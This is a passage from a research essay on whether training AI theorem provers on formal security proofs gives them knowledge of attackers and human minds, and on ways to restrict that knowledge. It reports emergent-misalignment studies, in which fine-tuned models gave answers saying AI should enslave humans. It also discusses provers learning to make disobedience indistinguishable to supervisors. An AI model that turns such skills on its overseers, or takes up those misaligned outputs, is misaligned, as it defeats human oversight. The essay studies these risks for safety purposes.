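Proofs like this teach a prover how to make obedience and disobedience look the same to somebody who is checking. That matters for the restriction because people who supervise an AI system would not want it to use this skill on them. However, a prover would learn much the same thing from noninterference, where the visitor must not be able to tell whether the owner did anything. Withholding voting specifications would therefore protect supervisors very little, and it would leave online elections without proofs against bribery and threats.

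### Attackers who hold mistaken beliefs

A password checker can't satisfy noninterference, because even a rejected guess reveals that the password is something else. The designer instead wants to know how much the checker reveals. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) argues that this depends on what the attacker believed beforehand.

Their example has three possible passwords. An informant has told the attacker that the password is A, but it is C. The attacker tries A, fails, and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, which rules out A and divides its probability between B and C in proportion to their earlier probabilities. He then tries B.

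| Password | Belief at the start | After A fails | After B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C (correct) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |

In this example, the error of a belief is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true password. The error starts at −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 bits, and falls to −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, after the first guess. The first guess therefore makes the attacker's belief more accurate by about 5.64 bits, and the second guess removes the last bit of error.

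Older methods measure a leak by how much it reduces the attacker's uncertainty. By that standard the first guess leaked nothing, because the attacker went from being nearly sure of A to thinking B and C equally likely. His uncertainty rose from about 0.16 bits to 1 bit, even though he got closer to the truth.

The gain of 5.64 bits is surprisingly large, given that less than 1.6 bits are enough to store one of three passwords. Most of the gain measures how wrong the informant was. An attacker who began with no opinion would gain only about 0.58 bits from the same failed guess and end up with the same beliefs, so the larger figure doesn't mean the password is in more danger.

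This specification contains a model of a mind, because it predicts how an agent's beliefs will change. But the agent reasons perfectly and knows the program's source code, and a prover only has to apply Bayes' rule to the numbers it receives. Clarkson and colleagues expect the attacker's beliefs to influence his guesses, but they don't require it, and they leave strategies that depend on belief to future work. The model therefore predicts what the attacker will believe after a guess, but not which guess he will make.

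A designer can also ask for a limit that covers many beliefs at once. Suppose there are n passwords, and the attacker gives each of them a probability of at least ε/n, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. The gain from a wrong guess is −log₂ of the probability he gave to being wrong. That probability is at least (n−1)ε/n, since each of the other n−1 passwords has at least ε/n. The gain is therefore at most

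−log₂(ε(n−1)/n).

In the example, n is 3 and ε is 0.03, which gives −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.64 bits, so the misinformed attacker is the worst case for that ε. If ε is 1, the attacker must consider all passwords equally likely, and a wrong guess among 16,384 passwords leaks less than 0.0001 bits. The proof requires a value for ε and can be done without knowing anybody's actual beliefs.

The same method can measure misinformation. Clarkson and colleagues consider a faulty checker that reverses its answer one time in ten. With this checker, the misinformed attacker's expected gain from his first guess drops to about 2.3 bits. When the checker wrongly accepts A, his belief moves about 3 bits further from the truth. A prover could use such calculations to design a program that misleads an ideal reasoner, though Bayes' rule alone would not be enough to mislead a real person.

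The probabilities in a specification can contain information about people. Clarkson and colleagues mention that a distribution could describe how users choose their passwords. A prover given realistic figures would learn which passwords are popular. If developers withheld those figures, the prover could still establish limits for all attacker beliefs that give each possible password at least some minimum probability. But it could not calculate the risk from an attacker with a good tip, who may get in on the first try.

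### Attackers who respond to payoffs

Most security proofs assume that an attacker will do anything within the capability bound, however little it gains. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) instead treats security as a game between a protocol designer and an outside attacker. According to Garay's abstract for a talk on this work, the properties the attacker tries to break depend on its utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. In one version, the function subtracts an amount for each participant the attacker corrupts.

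Suppose five machines each hold a share of a secret, and any three shares reveal it. The secret is worth v to the attacker, and taking over a machine costs c. An attacker who takes over k machines gets

v − kc if k is at least 3, and −kc otherwise.

With v = 50 and c = 20, taking over three machines loses the attacker 10, so the attacker does best by leaving them all alone. The secret is safe whenever v is less than 3c. Without the payoffs, a prover would have to report the system as insecure, because an attacker who takes over three machines learns the secret.

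Unlike in the reductions, the attacker's aims affect this proof. If a newspaper offers 70 for the secret, taking over three machines earns a profit of 10 and the theorem becomes false. The prover has to work out what an agent with certain wants will choose, so it is using a model of a mind, although a very simple one.

The payoffs let researchers prove things they otherwise couldn't. Garay and colleagues use knowledge of the attacker's incentives to get around known impossibility results. *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, by Groce, Katz and colleagues, studies how participants can agree on a value when an adversary controls some of them. Known results rule out agreement when the adversary controls half or more of the participants, but the paper shows that many such results fail for an adversary that maximizes certain natural utilities. *But Why Does It Work?*, by Badertscher,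 Garay and colleagues, applies the payoff framework to Bitcoin, which earlier work had found secure only if honest participants hold most of the computing power.

Withholding payoffs would be a minor limitation for a system like seL4, whose theorems already cover hostile programs that aren't designed for profit. It would be a much greater limitation for open networks, where anyone can join and nobody can guarantee an honest majority, because a proof based on incentives may be the only one available.

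These specifications also come closest to what the restriction is meant to prevent. To design a good protocol, a prover has to find rules under which the attacker's best choice is also the one the designer wants. Someone who manipulates people does something similar, but first has to find out what they want. In a payoff specification, the designer has already written down what the attacker wants, so the prover can treat finding the rules as an optimization problem.

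A prover that receives v and c doesn't need to know whether they fit any real attacker, but somebody does, because a proof based on the wrong payoffs doesn't show that the system is safe from real attackers. AI agents already write formal specifications from existing code, as in the Specula project. An agent that also had to estimate what a secret is worth to a criminal, or which guidelines bank customers will follow, would have to predict people before it could write the theorem.

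## What training on security proofs leaves in a prover

One specification gives a prover few clues about people, but every proof in the training data adjusts the same weights, so a pattern that is faint in each proof could become clear across thousands. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that puzzles reveal a little about their designers, and this matters more for training than for a single task. Training could also give a prover a lasting sense of where systems tend to leak.

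### Small models trained on the seL4 proofs

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AutoReal-Prover by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-source coding model with about seven billion weights. They continued its training on about 200,000 single steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation in English.

The prover attempted 660 theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proof. The proof steps for those theorems had been kept out of its training data, but it received the definitions and lemmas that the human-written proofs had used. With up to 256 attempts at each theorem, it proved 341, or 51.67%. With five attempts, it proved 37.12%.

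Two of the categories cover the properties discussed earlier. The prover solved 47 of 84 theorems (56%) in a file from the access-control proofs, which establish integrity, and 101 of 233 (43%) in the file on noninterference. Its combined rate was 47%, compared with 56% for the other eight categories. Security may not be the reason for the gap, because among categories with more than one theorem, the prover did worst on proofs that connect the C code to its specification (28%).

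Most of these theorems are small. The 341 accepted proofs contain 670 steps, or about two each, and proof engineers need many such lemmas to prove a result like the integrity theorem. AutoReal-Prover can fill in pieces of a security proof that people have already divided up, which is far less than finding the whole proof.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained to suggest one proof step at a time. A search program tries the suggestions in Isabelle and continues from the most promising results. If the search fails, it calls Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a goal to several older automatic provers. The full system proved 77.6% of the test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It also did better than the older methods on security and information-flow proofs.

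Both groups also tested their models without the training on seL4.

| Model and method | Test theorems | Proved before training on seL4 | Proved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no definitions or lemmas supplied | 105 about kernel invariants | 1% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, definitions and lemmas supplied | The same 105 | 6% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B, search without Sledgehammer | seL4 benchmark | 0.0% | 59.8% |
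| Qwen3-1.7B, search without Sledgehammer | seL4 benchmark | 0.1% | 57.1% |

The training clearly left something useful in the weights. The original models may already have seen the seL4 proofs, which are public, but they could make almost no use of them before fine-tuning, and about 94% of AutoReal-Prover's proofs differ from the human-written ones.

### What the training examples contain

In a typical example for AutoReal-Prover, a command replaces a kernel function's name with its definition, and the explanation is that this simplifies the goal without changing its meaning. Zhang and colleagues had the original Qwen model write these explanations from the lemma, the command, and the goals remaining before and after it. The explanations cover which lemmas a step uses, how the goals change, and how the step advances the proof. A model can learn all of this without any account of who might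 attack the kernel.

A prover does learn a good deal about the kernel itself from the examples. But in He and colleagues' work, about 61% of the 5.4 million rejected steps named a lemma, method or constant that didn't exist in that context. The models seem to have learned what seL4 names look like without remembering exactly which ones exist.

This training also involves a kind of human model unrelated to attackers. The AI models learn to predict the next step that a human proof engineer wrote, which is close to the imitation of human thinking that Kumar and Garrabrant count as a human model. Predicting that an engineer will simplify before splitting a goal into cases would hardly help anyone manipulate her, but a strict version of the restriction would rule out human-written proofs as training data, even those unrelated to security.

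A prover could learn from proofs it found itself, keeping only those the proof checker accepts. He et al. suggest collecting training data from successful searches this way, although they trained only on human-written proofs. People would still have to supply the theorems unless a program generated those too.

Searching for a proof also produces counterexamples, even when the theorem is true, because a badly chosen step can replace a provable goal with a false one. He et al. use two Isabelle tools, QuickCheck and Nitpick, to catch these false goals. For one theorem about adding machine words, their model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicate goals, and the tools found counterexamples to the goals produced by about 52% of the rest.

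These counterexamples mostly show that a proof step was bad, so they aren't attacks on seL4. He et al. use them to discard goals during the search, not to train the model. If developers later trained the model on these results, it could get somewhat better at spotting false claims, and therefore at finding attacks.

### Provers without special training

In *PROMISE*, Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) got good results on seL4 without training a model. Their system keeps a database of 72,749 intermediate goals from existing proofs. For each new goal, it looks up goals with a similar structure and shows an off-the-shelf model the steps that followed them, with the lemma names removed. It separately supplies names that are valid in the current context.

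The test theorems fall into three levels, and some concern access control and information flow. With a 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model, PROMISE proved 77 of 100 theorems at the first level, 36 of 100 at the second and 7 of 23 at the third. Selene, an earlier method reimplemented by Ahn and colleagues, proved 30, 2 and 2 with the same model and five attempts. Examples supplied with the task can thus replace much of what fine-tuning would otherwise put into the weights, so a prover's score on security theorems doesn't measure how much it knows about security after the task is over.

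The score isn't a reliable guide to the model's general ability either. PROMISE proved 125 of the 200 theorems at the first two levels with GPT-3.5-turbo and only 102 with the newer GPT-4.1. Ahn and colleagues suspect that their detailed prompt kept the stronger model from using better strategies of its own.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) asked a general coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7, to prove whole lemmas in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Each time Coq rejected a proof, a program returned the error and the agent tried again, up to 30 times. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory, and all 217 lemmas in a set that verifies parts of Rust's standard library. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over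 from Coq to Lean.

Other researchers have built security proofs on top of Iris, but these lemmas are not themselves integrity or noninterference theorems. Human proofs for Iris are also public, so we don't know how much the model remembered. Even so, the result makes it less likely that software verification requires a specialised prover. This agent also proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, of which earlier AI provers had solved barely one in eight.

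Some general models do worse. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), six open-weight models had one attempt at each of 100 theorems and proved between 0% and 12%. They could not correct a proof after an error, so the comparison with Claude Code partly measures the value of feedback. *IsabeLLM* (2026) used feedback, retrieved material and a counterexample generator for Isabelle proofs about consensus, and its best model succeeded 94.4% of the time.

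Like the zlib proof, all these results come from models that had already learned from human writing or code, so they can't show what a prover without mind models could do. They also don't isolate the effect of training on security proofs. Zhang and colleagues excluded the test theorems from training, but presumably not the many other access-control and information-flow proofs in seL4. In the hardest test by He and colleagues, the models did well on proofs about system initialization, which were absent from the training data, but the researchers did not hold out security proofs in the same way.

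As a first step, researchers could compare how well AutoReal-Prover and the Qwen model it came from find attacks and predict people's behavior. Both models are public, so this would require no new training. The comparison would show whether AutoReal-Prover's training changed those abilities, but not whether such training can create them in a model that starts without them. A drop in scores would be hard to interpret, because fine-tuning on narrow material can make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

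### Facts that no training example states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can work out a fact that its training examples imply but don't state. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and one city identified only by a code number. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions that depended on this. It did so without writing out any reasoning or being shown the distances again.

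In another experiment, a model trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. A third model, trained only on inputs and outputs of an unknown function, could describe the function. These inferences were unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures.

This is the best available reason to think a model could combine clues from many specifications. Removing every explicit statement about attackers from the training data would not by itself prevent the model from inferring something about them. Checking each training example separately wouldn't reveal the problem either, just as nobody could identify Paris from one distance.

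A prover trained only on formal material could probably do only part of what the models did in the city experiment, though. It could learn to locate an unknown point on a flat map, since the distances to three known places that aren't in a line are enough to fix it. To recognise the point as Paris and know what people eat there, it would also need to have learned about France from somewhere else, as Treutlein and colleagues' models already had.

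Suppose a prover trains on thousands of seL4 policies in which components that can receive messages from many others rarely have authority to write to their neighbors' memory. The prover could learn this pattern and use it to predict the next policy. It would then have learned something about how designers behave as a group, perhaps without having any concept of a designer. The pattern might reflect the designers' fear of a particular kind of attack, but without knowledge of people from another source, the prover would have little reason to connect the pattern with spies or criminals rather than faulty programs.

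A sufficiently capable system might come up with the idea of an agent on its own, because the idea gives a simple explanation for many patterns. Experiments on models that already have the idea can't show how likely that is.

### Insecure code and its wider effects

Another group of experiments shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior far outside the material it trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to them.

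Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They found it at rates of up to 40% and in models with as few as half a billion weights. A prover's small size therefore gives little reassurance if it begins as a language model.

Security flaws in training data don't corrupt every system that learns from them. Betley and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers still contained insecure code, but the wider misalignment didn't appear. The apparent intention behind the code made the difference, and a model can respond to that only if it has learned something about intentions.

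Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that strengthened when this kind of training made it misaligned. In the model's original training text, quotations from morally questionable characters activated the pattern most strongly. If they are right, the narrow training makes the model act more like a kind of character it had already read about.

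A prover trained only on formal material would have no such characters to draw on. Security proofs also differ from Betley and colleagues' training material, since a valid proof rules out flaws instead of hiding them from a user. Their result gives little reason to expect such a prover to become malicious. It gives more reason for caution about systems like AutoReal-Prover, which started with a model trained on human-written code, although its developers report nothing like emergent misalignment.

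Skill at attacking systems may not depend on security training either. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is the developer's own account, and outsiders can't test it by repeating the training with one ingredient left out. Mythos Preview also learned from human text, which includes a lot of writing about computer security.

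If a similar thing happens in provers, removing security proofs from the training data would achieve less than expected, because a prover that is good at reasoning about programs could find leaks the first time it was given a noninterference theorem. Any useful experiment has to compare provers of equal general ability. Otherwise, attack-finding scores would mix the effect of training on security proofs with the effect of being good at proofs.

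### An experiment with provers trained from scratch

To learn what security proofs add, researchers would have to train several provers without any ordinary human text. The provers should have the same design, size and amount of training, and differ only in some of the theorems they are trained on.

| Prover | Material in common | Additional material |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Generated mathematics and the kernel's definitions | Proofs that kernel functions return correct results |
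| Kernel security | The same | Integrity and confidentiality proofs about the same functions |
| Generated security | The same | Noninterference proofs for randomly generated machines |

The comparison prover's training has to include the seL4 kernel too. Otherwise, a prover trained on security proofs might find more attacks only because its training covered how seL4 works. The researchers would also match the additional proofs for length and difficulty, remove comments, and replace meaningful names with arbitrary symbols. All the provers would train on proofs found by search, so they don't learn to imitate human engineers.

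seL4 alone can't supply enough examples. He and colleagues extracted 181,887 proof steps from its training theorems. That was enough to fine-tune a small model, but probably far too few to train a capable one from nothing. Programs can generate much more. A machine with four states and three commands has twelve combinations of state and command, and each can lead to any of the four states, so there are 4^12, or 16,777,216, such machines. With eight states there are 8^24, or about 4.7 × 10^21. Many are the same machine with its states relabelled, but plenty of different ones remain.

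A program can check each small machine completely and label it secure or leaking. Random machines and policies also contain no clues about what anyone wanted to protect. If the kernel-security prover learned to predict agents and the generated-security prover didn't, a likely reason would be that people wrote the seL4 specifications.

The first test would measure how well each prover finds attacks. The researchers would give each prover new systems, plant a leak in half of them, and ask for either a security proof or a pair of runs that exposes the leak. A simple program can check both kinds of answer. Recent work on seL4 could supply harder cases. According to Proofcraft's abstract for the seL4 Summit, extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors required new proof techniques because the contents of virtual processors and floating-point units can stay in physical registers after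 the kernel switches programs. Researchers could keep those proofs out of training, then delete the kernel steps that protect the registers and see which provers find the resulting leaks.

A prover might do well on this test because it is good at finding errors of any kind. The researchers would therefore also plant errors that have nothing to do with security, such as a sorting routine that sometimes loses an item. Suppose the kernel-security prover finds 40% of the leaks and the comparison prover finds 30%, while on ordinary errors they find 35% and 32%. The gain that is specific to leaks is then

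(40 − 30) − (35 − 32) = 7 percentage points.

Chance could easily produce small differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to test each prover on about 1,400 separate problems. Training also involves randomness, so they would have to train each kind of prover several times. Otherwise they might mistake one lucky training run for an effect of the proofs.

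The second test would measure how well the provers predict agents, using problems written in a notation they can read. For example, a small program sees a token in room 1 and leaves. While it is away, something moves the token to room 2, and the program then returns to look for it. A prover that considers only where the token is will expect the program to go to room 2, while one that tracks the program's belief will expect room 1. Other problems could include agents with different goals, such as the locker thief who tries birth years first.

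For comparison, each prover would also predict mechanical processes that are equally complicated but involve no goals or beliefs. A model trained on ordinary text should be tested as well. If that model failed to predict the agents, the tests would be useless for detecting models of minds.

A low score could just mean that a prover had never been given this type of question. To check, the researchers could briefly train each prover on examples and count how many it needs to reach, say, 80% accuracy. A prover that already represents goals and beliefs in some form should need fewer examples than one that doesn't. Repeating the test with the mechanical problems would show whether it just learns everything faster.

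The results of the two tests could easily differ. Given the proof methods discussed so far, security training would plausibly improve attack finding but not prediction of agents. That result would support treating the two kinds of knowledge separately when developers design a restriction. If prediction of agents also improved, developers could no longer assume that a system stays ignorant of minds because its training data included no psychology. If neither improved, security proofs would be no more worrying as training data than other proofs about the same software.

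A negative result with small provers would not settle the question for large ones. Treutlein and colleagues found that smaller models were worse at inferring unstated facts, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes and look for a trend. They would also have to train the largest provers without the human text that today's strong models rely on. No published result on seL4 shows how capable such a prover would be, and if it were too weak to prove the theorems, the experiment would reveal little about what a prover can learn from them.

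## Keeping attacker knowledge out of a prover that must read the specification

Even if developers manage to train a prover that knows nothing about attackers, it will start learning about them from its first security task, because the specification has to state what an attacker can do and observe. Developers can't withhold that part, since without it there is no theorem to prove. They can only control what the prover learns in training and limit what else comes with the task.

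### Language models trained on filtered text

The closest experiments come from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out text related to biological weapons. They used harmless material as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and a baseline model got the unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, a program rejected documents containing two or more blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

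The researchers then gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions. On the standard test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they also used 868 questions that other models had failed to guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did much worse than the baseline on the removed subject, and at most slightly worse on others. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, they had recovered some of the knowledge but still scored below the baseline.

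Another test comes much closer to the prover's situation. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, but also saw the abstract, which contained the answer, in the open-book version. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the filtered model scored near chance on the closed-book version and almost as well as the baseline on the open-book version. Filtering had therefore removed the facts but left the model able to use them when they were supplied.

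The researchers could largely prevent this with circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads about the unwanted subject. But a prover has to reason about the specification it reads, so circuit breaking on that material would stop it from doing its job. No defence survived fine-tuning combined with the open-book test.

Filtering whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered text using about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the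 models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of keeping medical knowledge out of a model. In the first, the model could read medical tokens during training but wasn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder hid the tokens completely. Compared with a standard method for making a finished model forget, fine-tuning the knowledge back in took about 3 times as much text after the first and 13 times as much after the second. A model thus seems to learn something useful from text it only reads during training. Developers can't assume that comments left in training proofs are harmless just because the prover is never trained to write them.

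### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that removed knowledge can return through the prompt. Their example is a model that knows a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Developers who don't want it to reason about tigers can remove every mention of them, but a user can still define a tiger in one sentence using the remaining concepts. To prevent that, the developers would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and then the model could no longer reason about zebras. The argument also applies to a model that never trained on tigers. They make this case by argument rather than experiment, but the open-book results support it.

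The concept of an attack is just as easy to rebuild. A prover needs the concepts of an operation and a state to verify almost any program, and a noninterference theorem gives it the concept of states that look alike. Even if developers deleted every known attack from the training data, the prover would still have all the concepts it needs to work out what an attack is.

The definitions in an authentication logic can similarly reintroduce belief. The prover would then have a formal concept of belief, but no information about how people form beliefs or act on them.

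### How far the biology results carry over

The biology results apply best to facts about particular attacks, such as the fact that two programs can signal to each other through a shared cache. A model would probably learn this from a fairly small share of its training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge of this kind but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Earlier experiments found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior.

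The ability to find new attacks fits neither category well. FDR found the attack on Needham-Schroeder without any training data, so removing particular documents may not prevent a capable prover from doing the same. Rathi and Radford also point out that some text strengthens a capability without containing any knowledge of the subject. Ordinary proofs about programs could well strengthen attack finding in this way.

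A blocklist would work especially badly on formal security material. The definitions of integrity and noninterference don't refer to an attacker, so a list containing "attacker" and "malicious" would remove the explanations and leave the theorems. A filter that used context would do better with ambiguous terms such as Rathi and Radford's example, "virus", which may belong to medicine or to computer security. But it would still have to classify lemmas about kernel memory as security or ordinary correctness, and many are used to prove both.

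Knowledge of minds is harder to filter out, because almost everything people write contains some. A novel, a complaint to a landlord and a note explaining a software change all show what somebody wanted. Removing 8% of the documents would hardly make a difference, so developers would have to leave all ordinary human text out of the training data.

A prover trained that way would also get less from its context. The filtered biology models could use an abstract because they had still learned English and a good deal of biology. A prover trained only on formal material would have learned how programs work, which would help it use information about attacks, but it would have learned nothing about people. It could not interpret a comment that the likely attacker is a disgruntled employee. This suggests that context restores knowledge of attacks much more readily than it restores models of minds,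 though nobody has tested this with provers. The biology tests used multiple-choice questions, and the models were weaker than others of their size.

### People write the specification and keep the threat model

The simplest measure is to have people turn the threat model into a formal specification and give the prover only that specification. The prover then doesn't read what the attacker wants, who the accomplices are or why the designers excluded timing. It still gets the bound on the attacker's capabilities and the formal assumptions.

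Designers can often withhold the particular policy from the prover too, since the seL4 integrity theorem leaves it as a variable. They can then check the theorem's conditions for their own policy graph, in principle with an ordinary non-AI program.

This division of labor leaves people responsible for checking that the specification covers the threats, which no proof checker can verify. If the designer of the swimming pool locker forgets that thieves can hear, a prover that knows only about dials and handles can't point out the omission. A prover that read the threat model might have noticed that it mentions a thief with good hearing and the specification doesn't. People would have to make that comparison themselves, and large specifications are hard to read.

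Developers could get help from a second AI system that has the knowledge about people withheld from the first, though the project as a whole would still contain models of minds. A mistake or deliberate omission by the second system could also do more damage, and no proof checker would catch it. The arrangement makes sense if developers want to restrict the system that does the hardest reasoning and can supervise the other one closely.

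### Neutral names and no comments

Developers can also delete the comments and replace every name with an arbitrary symbol. A program can do this, record which symbol replaced each name, and translate the finished proof back. The proof checker then checks the translated proof against the original theorem, so renaming doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Replacing names with random symbols may make proofs harder to find, though. *Passport* (2022) describes a system for the proof assistant Coq designed to learn from names. It splits "posnatEq", for instance, into "posnat" and "Eq", so that it can use what it learned from earlier proofs with similar names. Splitting random symbols this way would be useless.

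*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested renaming on 68 elementary problems about natural numbers in Lean. A program randomly replaced characters in the name of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem, at five levels from light to complete scrambling. The models could use only the definitions and earlier theorems in the prompt, plus a limited set of proof commands. Each model attempted every theorem five times at each level and five times with the original names.

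| Model | Time per problem after renaming | Share of problems proved after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Longer | Lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Longer | Lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Longer | No significant change |
| GPT-5 | Longer | No significant change |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Longer | No significant change |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their results suggest that a good prover can manage without meaningful names, but a test of this size could easily miss a small effect. The problems are also far simpler than those in seL4, where a single theorem may depend on hundreds of definitions. Li found that partial scrambling sometimes did more harm than complete scrambling, possibly because the remains of familiar names misled the models. Developers who rename symbols should therefore probably rename all of them.

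Provers can be sensitive to wording in other ways. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems into mathematically equivalent forms, for example by reordering terms, in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* With eight attempts per problem, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of one set in the original form and 71.1% after rewriting. On another set, its score fell from 61.7% to 59.7%. These changes go beyond renaming, so the results don't measure the effect of renaming alone.

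Olejniczak and colleagues also found a partial remedy. With 64 attempts per problem on the second set, the prover solved 66.8% of the problems in their original wording, but 68.8% when it spread the attempts over eight rewritten versions of each. Developers could similarly try several sets of neutral names. Some older provers represent a formula as a graph and ignore variable names by design, but they have struggled with harder problems.

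### What a renamed seL4 definition still discloses

The integrity theorem's rule for changes to kernel objects is a good test. The table uses simplified notation to show the three cases described earlier, before and after renaming. In it, x is the object, e is an endpoint and m is a message. A change to x is acceptable if any one case applies.

| Case | With meaningful names | With neutral names |
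|---|---|---|
| The object belongs to the subject | label(x) = subject | f(x) = a |
| The object stays as it was | after(x) = before(x) | q(x) = p(x) |
| A waiting thread receives a message | waits(x, e), and Send is in authority(subject, label(e)), and after(x) = deliver(before(x), m) | R(x, u), and k is in G(a, f(u)), and q(x) = D(p(x), v) |

Renaming hides that the rule is about computers. A reader of the right-hand column can't tell that x may be a thread, that k means permission to send, or that a is a program the designers may not trust. The rule would fit equally well in an office where a clerk may change only his own files, except that he may deliver a letter to a colleague who is waiting for mail if the office rules let him write to the colleague's tray.

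The structure still shows that f sorts objects into groups, that a may do anything within its own group, and that a needs a permission recorded in G to act outside it. The third case shows exactly what a can change once it has that permission. Together, these facts completely bound what a can do in these cases, and renaming can't remove any of them without changing the theorem.

To prove the theorem, the prover also needs the definitions of R and D and a description of every kernel call, and these contain further clues. A block size of 4,096, for example, would suggest computer memory to a reader who knows that many processors divide memory into pages of 4,096 bytes. Developers could replace some numbers with variables, but the proof may depend on the specific values.

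A prover that trained on the original seL4 files might even recover the names. *Matching concepts across HOL libraries* (Gauthier and Kaliszyk, 2014) describes a program that finds the same mathematical concept in three proof libraries, including Isabelle's, from the form of the theorems about it. The theorem that x × y = y × x becomes the pattern a(x, y) = a(y, x), with the name of multiplication removed. Addition fits this pattern too, so the program compares all the patterns that two symbols share and gives rare ones more weight. It accepts the best match, uses it to improve the remaining comparisons, and repeats. It found 398 pairs of matching constants and types. A follow-up, *Sharing HOL4 and HOL Light proof knowledge* (2015), explains that two objects with enough properties in common will eventually match even if the libraries define them differently.

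The same method could probably match a renamed seL4 specification to the public one. In Li's experiment, no model tried to map the scrambled terms back to the familiar ones, although the structure of ordinary arithmetic was still there. That is only weak reassurance, since nobody asked them to. Renaming is safest with a prover that has never seen the named version, because it has nothing to compare the symbols with.

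### Sending one lemma at a time

People could also split the theorem into lemmas and send each to the prover in a fresh session. The prover would learn almost nothing about security from a lemma about adding two machine words, and it couldn't combine the lemmas if the sessions shared no memory.

But a lemma is hard to prove without the definitions and lemmas around it, and AutoReal-Prover scored much lower when these weren't supplied. *IsabeLLM* recommends giving the model any custom theories that a file imports, though its own tests avoided the need for this by keeping everything in one file. For Lean, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes searching the library for useful results as central to nontrivial automated proofs. An ordinary search program could do this outside the prover and supply only the best matches, but each definition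 it supplied would still give the prover a little more information.

Somebody also has to find the right lemmas, which is often the hardest part of a proof. If people do it, they give up much of the help they wanted from the prover, and if another AI system does it, that system has access to the whole theorem.

Splitting also fails to hide some of the most informative steps. When the proof about the visitor's delete call got stuck, the remaining goal was to show that two secret bits are equal. That goal is short enough to send as a single lemma, and together with the definition of the call it reveals the whole leak. Splitting therefore makes sense for routine lemmas, but for the central steps of a noninterference proof it would take a lot of work while hiding little.

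### No training on security tasks

Developers can freeze the prover's weights while it works on security, so that nothing it reads or finds carries over to the next task. They also have to delete saved sessions, or at least keep them out of future training. Together, these steps prevent the prover from gradually combining clues from thousands of specifications, but they don't affect what it can work out within one session.

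The biology experiments suggest that this measure is worthwhile. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing subject restored some of the knowledge they lacked, while fine-tuning them on ordinary encyclopedia text did not. By analogy, developers might be able to continue training a prover on pure mathematics with less risk, though proofs about programs are much closer to security than an encyclopedia is to biological weapons.

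Leaving security proofs out of training could make the prover much weaker, since the small models trained on seL4 proofs could prove almost nothing in that project before that training. Developers could recover some of the lost ability by retrieving similar proof steps from a database, as PROMISE does. The database would contain the same knowledge, but people could read it, delete entries and decide which tasks may use it. EleutherAI suggests something similar for biology, where a filtered model would get access to sensitive databases only when working for trusted users. A prover could likewise have access to the security database only during security tasks.

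### Counterexamples go to people

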